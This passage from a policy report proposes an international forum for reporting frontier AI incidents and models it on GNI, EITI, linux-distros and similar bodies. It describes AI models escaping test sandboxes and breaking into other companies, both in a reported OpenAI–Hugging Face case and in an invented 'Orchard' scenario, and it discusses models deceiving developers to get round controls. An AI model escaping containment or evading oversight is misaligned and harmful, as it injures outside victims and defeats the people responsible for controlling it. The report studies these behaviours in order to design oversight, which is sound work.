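The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a founding member of GNI, left in October 2013, four months after Edward Snowden's first revelations about American surveillance. It said it could no longer sign joint statements because secrecy orders had kept member companies from telling fellow members about government interference with the companies' security. It objected that its membership lent its reputation to companies whose most important conduct it could not check, though it did not accuse GNI's staff of bad faith.

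GNI had also been pressing the US government to let companies disclose more, and some of them had sued for permission. In January 2014 the companies won the right to publish rough numbers of the secret orders they received. An organisation can therefore push for disclosure from inside, but it must be able to say publicly what it was not allowed to see. A forum's validators should list every log, model version and government order that they requested and did not get, so that readers can tell a system that passed inspection from one that nobody inspected.

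Access Now, another digital rights group, had a different reason for leaving the Partnership on AI in October 2020. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft had founded the Partnership in 2016 to study good practice in AI with civil society. Non-profits came to make up more than half of its members. Access Now wrote that civil society had a shrinking role and that it had not seen the Partnership change the companies' attitudes. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that allows mass surveillance, and the companies were unlikely to support such a ban as a group.

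The Partnership had no assessors and no power to make members disclose anything. It published guidance and gave people from different sectors a place to meet, so Access Now was partly judging it by a purpose it was not built to serve. But campaign groups have few staff, and years of meetings take up much of their time. A forum that wants them to stay should tell them at the start which decisions they can influence.

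### "Not Fit-for-Purpose"

MSI Integrity began at Harvard Law School's human rights clinic and spent about ten years studying multi-stakeholder initiatives. In July 2020 it published *Not Fit-for-Purpose*, a review of 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies or governments, including EITI and GNI. The review compared their rules on membership, monitoring and complaints, and drew on existing studies of their effects and MSI Integrity's work with the organisations.

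MSI Integrity concluded that these initiatives had not held companies to account for abuses, protected people's rights or given victims a remedy. Few gave a seat on the governing body to the people they were supposed to protect, such as farm workers or villagers near a mine. Civil society groups had seats but much less money and time than companies. Many standards were narrow, and monitors often relied on short, announced visits or on what the company told them. Complaints procedures, where they existed, seldom led to compensation. MSI Integrity still thought the initiatives were useful for building trust and trying out ideas, as long as governments did not treat them as a substitute for regulation.

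Defenders of such bodies reply that they were never meant to replace the law, and that they can act where governments are unwilling or unable to. This fairly describes GNI, since no government was going to inspect how well a company resisted government demands. EITI's executive director, Mark Robinson, points to "growing evidence that transparency is delivering tangible results" (EITI's progress report for 2025). The studies above support this claim for some countries but not others.

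The review is also limited because it mostly examined how the initiatives were designed and could not show what would have happened without them. Its criticism of monitoring is harder to answer, because a monitor who sees only what the company has prepared will miss a well-hidden abuse, even if the company means well. Its point about seats applies to AI too. Most proposals for a forum include developers, governments and experts but leave out the people affected by an incident, such as hospital patients or the staff who have to restore a hacked system.

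### Finding a second source for AI

Evaluators of frontier models usually work with what the developer provides. For some facts about AI, someone other than the developer also has evidence, and a forum could start with those facts.

Incidents are the best candidates for comparing two parties' records. When OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July, both companies had records of what happened, and an investigator could compare the times and actions in each. Using the victim's logs, the investigator could detect a report that left out half of the attack, but could not learn why the agents had escaped. Customers, security firms and cloud providers could supply similar records. A forum should let these other witnesses report as well, because a victim that fears embarrassment might agree with the developer to keep quiet, much like Delta and the minister.

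Two lists of incidents would also allow a rough estimate of how many are missing from both. Biologists use much the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose developers report 40 incidents in a year, outsiders report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The developers reported 12 of the outsiders' 30, or 40 per cent. If they reported the same share of all incidents, their 40 reports would imply a total of about 100. The two lists together contain 58, which leaves about 42 that nobody reported. This estimate would probably be too low, because serious incidents are more likely than minor ones to appear on both lists.

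The cloud company or data centre that supplied a developer's computing power could be a second source of information about its use. The supplier's bills and electricity use could reveal a large training run that the developer had left out of its reports. They would reveal little about what the model could do, and they would be weaker evidence about Google because it owns many of its data centres. Once a model is released, an evaluator can buy access under another name and check whether the model behaves like the version the developer supplied for testing.

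Hardly anyone outside the company can confirm what an unreleased model did on an internal test. The closest thing to a second source is an employee who saw the result, so the Paris Declaration's promise of confidential channels for whistleblowers is more valuable than it looks. An employee may be mistaken or hold a grudge, but a validator could use her account to work out which logs to ask for. Without it, the validator could follow the whole procedure and never learn that the test had taken place.

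## A forum assembled from these parts and tested on an example incident

The table compares nine existing bodies on the six design choices.

| Body | Mandate | Membership | Decision rule | Access to information | Funding and legal home | Breach and exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Share AI security flaws and warnings | Six American companies | One director per member | Members only | Members' fees; United States | Terms unpublished |
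| Hiroshima framework | Publish reports on risk management | Organisations from eligible countries | OECD runs it for the G7 | Open | OECD | Removal from the public list |
| Internet Governance Forum | Discuss internet policy | Anyone | Makes no decisions | Open | United Nations and donors | Nothing to breach |
| IETF | Write internet standards | Anyone, as an individual | Rough consensus | Open | Partly the Internet Society; United States | Anyone may ignore a standard |
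| ICANN | Coordinate domain names | Reserved seats for constituencies | Board votes, governments advise | Board decisions public by default | Fees on domain names; California | Loss of a contract |
| Apache | Look after open-source code | Elected individuals | Reasoned veto on code, vote on releases | Open | Sponsors and donors; United States | Leave and copy the code |
| linux-distros | Prepare fixes for secret flaws | Distributions that meet nine conditions | Openwall sets the rules | Members only, for up to 14 days | Hosted by Openwall | A leaker must own up and investigate |
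| EITI | Publish oil and mining payments | Countries, companies, civil society | 13 of 21 votes, with a third of each group | Accounts and validations public | Governments and companies; Norway | Suspension, then expulsion |
| GNI | Check how companies handle government demands | Companies, rights groups, academics, investors | Board, half of it companies | Assessors see cases, the public sees summaries | Members' fees and grants; United States | Every company passed the first three rounds |

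The IETF, ICANN, Apache and linux-distros have done their main jobs for many years, and EITI has got governments and companies to publish figures they used to keep secret. Each of the five has a narrow job, and participants usually lose something if they cheat or leave. A company that ignores an internet standard may sell equipment that does not connect, a registry can lose its contract, and a Linux distribution that leaks secrets may stop getting early warnings of security flaws. Outsiders can also check much of the work by running the software, repeating a calculation or comparing two sets of accounts, but they cannot check GNI's assessments in these ways.

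The five models differ most in whom they admit. The IETF can admit anyone because it has few secrets to protect. Linux-distros admits almost nobody, which works because it has to keep each secret for only a few days. ICANN and EITI reserve seats for constituencies because their members' interests conflict. Apache and the IETF don't need reserved seats because most of their disagreements have a technical answer.

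A transparency forum would have both kinds of work. It could write its incident form in public meetings, but it would have to handle a live incident in a small group, and its members would disagree about publication however good the technical evidence was. No single one of these bodies is therefore a complete model for the forum.

### An illustrative design

The following design is an illustration, and negotiators would change many of its numbers. The table lists each rule with its source and the failure it is meant to prevent.

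| Feature | Rule | Taken from | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board | 20 directors: eight from governments, four from developers, four from organisations exposed to incidents (such as hospitals and banks), four from research and civil society | EITI, ICANN | Leaving out the people affected |
| Affiliation limits | One director per government or company group; at most four directors from one country, including at most two from developers | Kubernetes, Knative, ICANN's regional limits | One employer or country filling the seats |
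| Charter, budget and forms | 13 of 20 votes, including a third of each constituency | EITI | Two constituencies overruling a third |
| Publication | Automatic on a set date, unless an access panel votes for delay | linux-distros, ICANN | A company's veto over bad news |
| Access panel | Three people, drawn by lot every quarter from 30 vetted candidates with no ties to developers | IETF | Companies or staff choosing friendly judges |
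| Staff | Separate teams help reporters and validate reports | Weakness in EITI's validation | Staff judging work they helped to prepare |
| Funding | Governments 60 per cent, developers 30, foundations and other members 10; no government above 15 | SCSP's proposal, CVE's contract crisis | Dependence on one payer |
| Host country | Switzerland, with legal protection for the forum's accounts and good-faith decisions | RISC-V, AFRINIC | A lawsuit that freezes the forum |
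| Appeals | One panellist rules within 48 hours, the full panel within 14 days | ICANN's emergency stage | Reviews that take 21 months |

Under the voting rule, three of the four developers could block a change to the incident form, as could three directors from either of the other small constituencies. None of these groups could block a report, because publication needs no vote. The board also could not abolish a constituency's seats without that constituency's consent, a protection the Linux Foundation's individual supporters did not have in 2016. Hospitals and banks would find it hardest to fill their seats, since few of them can spare a security manager for board meetings, so the forum should pay them for the manager's time.

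The staff would draw each quarter's three-person panel in advance, using public lottery numbers, so that the draw does not reveal that an incident is under way. Random selection gives only limited protection. If six of the 30 candidates secretly favoured developers, they would have about a 9 per cent chance of a majority on any one panel, and about a one in three chance of at least one majority in a year. Two panellists could delay publication for up to 90 days, but a longer delay would need all three, because the six would hold all three places in only about one in 200 draws.

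A budget of $40 million a year would be more than ten times the Frontier Model Forum's income, though less than the $57.8 million contract behind CVE. Governments would pay $24 million, at most $6 million each. Developers would pay $12 million in proportion to their revenue, and would get no extra votes for paying more. Ideally, governments would collect the developers' share as a levy, so that a company could not cut the forum's income by leaving. New York's RAISE Act already makes large developers pay proportional shares of the costs of the office that administers it, according to the New York State Senate.

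None of the leading frontier developers is based in Switzerland, so they have less political weight there than in California. Swiss law also allows legal immunities for some bodies that are not purely intergovernmental, such as Gavi, the vaccine alliance. A custodian in another country would keep an encrypted copy of the confidential reports.

### Four access levels

The forum needs to sort a report's contents before it can decide who sees them. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposed three categories: development and deployment, risks and harms, and safeguards. Only governments would receive details of development and deployment, such as training data, computing power and upcoming training runs. Governments, other developers and independent experts would all receive information on safeguards and on risks and harms, including near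 misses. Reports to other developers and experts could leave out the reporting developer's name, but governments would see it.

The proposal was written when an executive order by President Biden required American developers to report to the government. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the categories are still useful because they let a forum withhold a company's plans from its rivals while still sharing its accidents with them. Kolt and colleagues admit that the categories overlap, since a new alignment technique can be both a safeguard and a commercial secret, so somebody has to classify each item.

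They also proposed reciprocity, under which a developer receives other companies' reports only if it contributes its own. This design applies reciprocity to routine reports, where it is a good incentive, but never to urgent warnings. If a developer refused to join and the forum withheld a warning about an attack on its model, the developer's customers would suffer for its decision.

Kolt and colleagues left open when developers should report. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, argued for starting before training begins, so that governments and evaluators have time to prepare. He built on commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and listed eight things they could share:

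1. the expected start and end dates of training;
2. the expected amount of computing;
3. a description of the training data;
4. the expected capabilities, and whether they approach a risk threshold;
5. plans for monitoring the model during training;
6. the location, owner, energy source and computing power of each data centre used;
7. physical, personnel and computer security;
8. who will test the model, with what resources and for how long.

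Belfield thinks companies could easily publish the last item, because they usually name their evaluators after training anyway. A company could tell the public whether its security measures meet its commitments and give the details only to trusted recipients, such as its home government. He weighs the public benefit of disclosing dates, computing and data against the commercial cost, but doesn't decide which is greater. He expects no competition-law problem when a company gives this information to the public or a government, but sees more risk when rivals share it directly with one another.

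Several items on his list can be checked against one another. Suppose a developer reports a data centre that can perform 10^20 operations a second, a training run of 90 days, and a total of 3 × 10^25 operations. Chips in training rarely reach their full speed, but even at 40 per cent of it they would perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, ten times the reported total. The company may have used most of the chips for something else. A validator could ask it to explain the gap, and electricity bills could help to test the explanation.

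The list has no separate item for how a company will contain a model during testing. A government that received all eight items might know that a hacking test was coming but not whether the model could reach the internet. This design adds a ninth item, a notice before any test in which the developer switches off safeguards against cyberattacks.

The forum would use four levels.

| Level | Contents | Who may see it, and for what | Longest secrecy |
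|---|---|---|---|
| Response | Full logs, working attacks, victims' names | Validators and the people who must stop the incident, to stop and investigate it | 90 days |
| Defence | Warnings, traces of an attack, temporary protections | Security staff at developers, cloud companies, institutes, hospitals and others that qualified in advance, to protect systems | 14 days |
| Oversight | Training plans, unpublished test results, security arrangements | Validators and government institutes, to assess risks and prepare; no rival developers | Until the model's release, or 12 months if sooner |
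| Public | Notices, reports, yearly counts | Anyone, for any purpose | None |

The Traffic Light Protocol sorts information by how widely it may circulate, but the forum's levels also separate readers by what they need. For example, a rival's engineers should see the traces of an attack but not the training plan, while a ministry preparing for a new model needs the plan but doesn't need a working attack.

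The sender proposes a level, and the forum's duty officer decides within four hours and records a reason and an expiry date. Until the officer decides, the report stays at the response level. The sender, anyone the report names, and any member that received a less detailed version can challenge the decision. One panellist rules within 48 hours. Instructions for an attack and details of security measures still in use never become public automatically, but the forum must disclose that it holds them and, once a year, how many it holds.

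### Reporting duties the forum could build on

Three existing sets of rules already tell frontier developers to report incidents to a public authority.

| Rule | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary way to meet the EU's AI Act |
| Trigger | "Critical safety incident" | Same definition | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach |
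| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Public result | Yearly anonymised report, from 2027 | Yearly report with anonymised data, from 2028 | None required |

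The deadlines matter less than the definition of an incident. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers four kinds:

- tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
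- a model's use of deception to get round its developer's controls, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and occurs outside a test designed to provoke it.

If a model broke into a company and copied its customers' records, the incident would usually fall outside all four categories. New York's shorter deadline would not help, because the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies California's definition. The 72-hour rule only brings in reports of the same few incidents sooner, although *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) presents it as a marked departure from California's law.

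The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 exposed this gap. *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company* (Bailey, 2026) says the attack would not have triggered a report under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* agrees about California, and adds that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running. This overstates the exclusion, which applies only to the fourth kind of incident. If a model escaped from a test and someone died as a result, the developer would still have to report it.

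The European Commission's *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025) describes two separate reporting duties in the EU. Article 73 of the AI Act covers AI systems in high-risk uses, and Article 55 covers the most capable general-purpose models. The Code of Practice gives the details for those models. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. It then sends updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and files a final report within 60 days after that.

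The European reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, so a company that does not look closely gets more time. The Code partly deals with this by telling companies to watch police reports, the media and incident databases, and to make it easier for outsiders to report. It is less clear how the rules apply to an unreleased model that attacks a company outside Europe. Companies can also comply with the Act by means other than the Code, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to begin only in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* doubts that this will hold in practice.

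A forum could not simply collect these reports from the authorities. California may pass them to its legislature, its governor, state agencies and the federal government, but its law mentions no foreign or international recipient. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) lets the office share reports with "other governmental entities", which might include a foreign ministry but probably not a Swiss association with companies on its board. Developers would have to send the forum a copy themselves, or legislators would have to add the forum to the lists of permitted recipients.

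A common form would make it easy to send a second copy of a report. The EU already has a template for serious incidents, which Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* dates to November 2025. *Towards AI Transparency and Accountability*, by Buckley, Byrne and colleagues, proposed a similar arrangement for registers of AI systems, in which a global technical foundation would maintain the data format and a system of identifiers, and each jurisdiction would decide what to require and what to publish. For incidents, a developer could fill in one form, and software could send each authority the parts its law requires. The forum's version should have a lower threshold and cover any case in which a model gets into an outsider's systems without permission. The cybersecurity appendix by Kolt and colleagues already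 lists access to an "unauthorized network" as something to report.

### From the first hour to day 90

Orchard, an invented developer in California, is testing how well an unreleased model can hack with its safeguards switched off. The model finds an unknown flaw in the server that supplies Orchard's software packages and uses it to reach the internet. It then looks for the answers to the test, using a stolen password to enter the systems of Lakeside, an invented company in Nairobi that stores records for 40 hospitals. Lakeside's staff notice thousands of strange requests and block them, but do not know who sent them. Orchard, Lakeside and both their governments belong to the forum.

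| Time since Lakeside's report | Who learns of it | What stays secret | Who checks | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Duty officer and Kenya's AI institute; all developers get a query | Lakeside's name, patients' data | Duty officer reviews Lakeside's first logs | Nothing |
| Hour 24 | The 40 hospitals, the American institute, makers of the package software | The flaw, except from those fixing it | Orchard confirms that its model was responsible | Nothing |
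| Day 2 | Everyone at the defence level | Working attack, Lakeside's name | Institutes test the suggested protections | Nothing |
| Day 5 | The public | The flaw, the model's full abilities | A panellist hears Orchard's objection | Short notice naming Orchard |
| Day 14 | The public | Attack instructions | Validators compare both companies' logs | The flaw and how to fix it |
| Day 30 | The public | Training methods | Validators repeat the test at Orchard | Interim report |
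| Day 90 | The public | Attack instructions, patients' data | Panel reviews every remaining secret | Final report |

Lakeside can report without knowing that an AI system was involved. The duty officer sends every member developer the times of the attack and the internet addresses it came from, and each developer must say in writing within 12 hours whether its systems were responsible. KQED reported that in July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it with its own test. A query could shorten such a delay, but only if the developer searches its logs properly.

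Orchard finds a match after nine hours, stops the test and preserves its records. Both companies file hashes of their logs with the forum so that neither can alter them unnoticed. The hospitals learn which passwords to change, and the makers of the package software start work on a fix. Orchard must also lend Lakeside either analysts or a model that will examine attack code. Hugging Face needed that kind of help in July. According to Bailey, safety filters on American models blocked its investigation of an attack by an American company's models, so it used an open Chinese model instead.

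On day three, Orchard objects to being named, arguing that attackers will learn from the notice which company has an unusually capable model to steal. The panellist on duty decides that the notice should name Orchard but leave out how well the model performed on the test. Anonymity would protect Orchard little, because a few hundred people at Orchard, Lakeside and the hospitals already know which company it is. Lakeside stays unnamed for another week while the hospitals tell their patients.

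The validators are one member of the forum's staff, one specialist from the British institute and one independent evaluator. Lakeside's logs contain 11,400 actions, but Orchard's record of the attack has only 9,100. The missing 2,300 came from a second machine that Orchard had not searched, and that machine's logs show that the model also entered two other companies' systems. Similarly, in the real case, ThaiCERT's *OpenAI Discloses Additional Details on AI Model Test Escape* (2026) reported ten days after OpenAI's first account that the attack had affected more organisations and services than OpenAI had first said.

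The victims' logs cannot show why the model left its test environment. Orchard says it repeated the test 200 times after a repair and saw no further escape. This is weak evidence, because if the model still tried to escape once in 1,000 runs, there would be an 82 per cent chance of seeing no attempt in 200 runs. The validators would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one. They ask for those runs, and Orchard has to pay for the computing.

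The interim report answers questions that Bailey said OpenAI had left open: when the developer first knew, who detected the attack, how long the agents were loose, and whether they had other targets. It also lists any earlier escapes by the same model, with dates. That week, OpenAI had disclosed some earlier escapes but not their dates, according to Fortune (2026). Orchard refuses to show the validators part of its training data, and the report records the refusal.

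By day 90 the public has the sequence of events, the number of victims, the results of the 3,000 runs and Orchard's response. Other developers can use this information to change their test environments, and the hospitals can use it to decide whether they still trust Lakeside. The full logs remain restricted to the two institutes and the validators for another 90 days, because all three panellists agree that the logs contain attack instructions and patients' data that nobody has yet been able to separate from the rest. The final report discloses this extension.

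### The same incident in a club and in the open

If Orchard instead belonged to a developers-only group with terms like the Frontier Model Forum's, it could report the package flaw to its rivals' engineers within hours of finding it. They would probably fix their servers sooner than under the international forum, because there would be no duty officer to consult and every recipient could use the information at once.

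Lakeside would not be a member. It would report the break-in to the police and perhaps a Kenyan agency, neither of which would have a list of developers to question. Orchard might take a week to notice the escape, as nobody would have asked it to search. It could then describe the flaw to the club without mentioning Lakeside. No outsider would compare the logs, so the two other victims might never find out. The public would read whatever Orchard chose to publish and would take Orchard's record of 9,100 actions as complete.

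If participation were fully open, with a public mailing list like the IETF's, Lakeside could post its logs in the first hour. Thousands of people could study them, and one might recognise the test that the model was trying to pass. Orchard might then be identified sooner than through the forum's query. Outsiders would also find it hard to conceal the second machine once the other two victims had read the thread and searched their own systems.

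But the logs would contain patients' names and a password that still worked at other companies. Attackers could use both immediately and look for the same flaw in other package servers while the makers were still writing a fix, so Lakeside's lawyers would probably forbid the post. Orchard's lawyers would tell its engineers to say nothing in public. That would leave the list with few facts from insiders and many theories, some of them from language models.

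The forum is slower than the club and worse than the open list at bringing in strangers who might help. It is better at connecting the victim to the developer and at checking the developer's account, but only if Orchard answers the query honestly.

### If the developer stays silent

Suppose Orchard finds the match but answers no. The forum has no power to search Orchard's computers. The validators could ask the cloud company that hosts Orchard's test machines. That company would recognise the internet addresses, but it might refuse to answer without a court order. If the model had reached Lakeside through a hijacked machine elsewhere, the addresses would point to the wrong company. If Lakeside had never noticed the break-in, there would be no query.

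Suppose that admitting the incident would cost Orchard $200 million in lawsuits and lost sales, and that a lie would have a 20 per cent chance of coming out. If it did, Orchard would lose the $200 million and pay a penalty as well. Admitting the incident would cost less on average only if the penalty exceeded $800 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and the law would not require this incident to be reported. If better evidence raised the chance of exposure to 80 per cent, a penalty of just over $50 million would be enough.

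Real companies also worry about their reputation and their staff, and nobody can measure the odds this precisely. Still, the calculation is a good reason to spend more on finding second sources than on negotiating large fines. Kolt and colleagues suggested that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. The largest companies could afford a $60 million deposit that they would forfeit for a false answer, though smaller developers would need a lower one.

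An Orchard engineer who knew about the match would be the best second source. California protects employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report certain dangers or violations to the attorney general, a federal authority or responsible colleagues. The provision does not list an international forum among the recipients. It also requires the employee to have reasonable cause to believe that there is a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act, and an engineer might not be sure that this incident qualified. Governments that joined the forum should extend their protection to reports to its validators.

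### If a government classifies the report

The American government might decide that Orchard's report reveals a hacking ability with military value, and classify it. Orchard's staff could then face prosecution for sending their logs to the forum, and any American validator with access would face the same risk. The forum's Swiss office would not protect them. California's reporting duty might not either, since the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and it excludes risks from lawful federal activity.

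Kenya's government would not be bound by the classification, and Lakeside would still have its own logs. The forum could use those logs to warn hospitals and publish the victim's account, but it could not explain how the model had escaped or confirm that Orchard had fixed the problem.

The timing of Orchard's filing would matter. If Orchard had lodged a hash and a one-line description in the first hour, the forum would have a record that a report existed before anyone classified it. If the law allowed it, the final report could then include an entry such as "developer's logs withheld by government order". Publishing that entry would apply a lesson from GNI, whose assessors could not examine secret surveillance orders. But a government could also order Orchard not to file anything, which would leave the forum no better informed than if the company had lied.

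Member governments could promise to classify only the dangerous details and to release a warning within 24 hours. Most would probably add an exception for national security, and each would decide for itself when the exception applied. The promise would still be useful for ordinary incidents, but it would be least reliable for the most capable models, because those are the ones intelligence agencies have the most reason to want for themselves.

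### If China or the United States stays outside

If the United States were not a member, Orchard could still join as a company. It would have to check every warning against American export rules, and the Commerce Department could stop it from sharing at any time. The forum would have no American institute to help validators and no American levy to collect from developers. Its best remaining leverage would come from the European market, if the EU required companies that sell there to send the forum their incident reports. Orchard might accept that for a released model but argue that the EU had no say over an unreleased one.

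If China stayed outside the forum, the forum could still handle Orchard's incident in almost the same way. It would fail if a Chinese developer's model entered Lakeside instead and no Chinese company answered the query. Anyone can also download many Chinese models and run them outside the developer's servers, so even a cooperative developer might have no logs of the attack. The forum would then depend on cloud companies and victims for evidence, as ordinary cybercrime investigators do.

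Chinese membership would pose its own difficulty, because Chinese companies must report flaws in their products to the state within two days. The response level limits the damage by admitting people according to their task. A Chinese engineer would see an unfixed flaw only if her company had to repair it. The same rule would apply to an American engineer, whose government might also want to exploit the flaw. Everyone at the defence level would get the traces and temporary protections, which are less useful to an attacker than details of the flaw, though a skilled attacker might still work out the flaw from them.

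A forum without either country could begin with reports from hospitals, banks and other users, much as Wong's pilot would. It would learn of incidents noticed by people outside the AI developers, and could warn other hospitals. But it would have to rely on an employee willing to risk reporting escapes that only a developer had seen.
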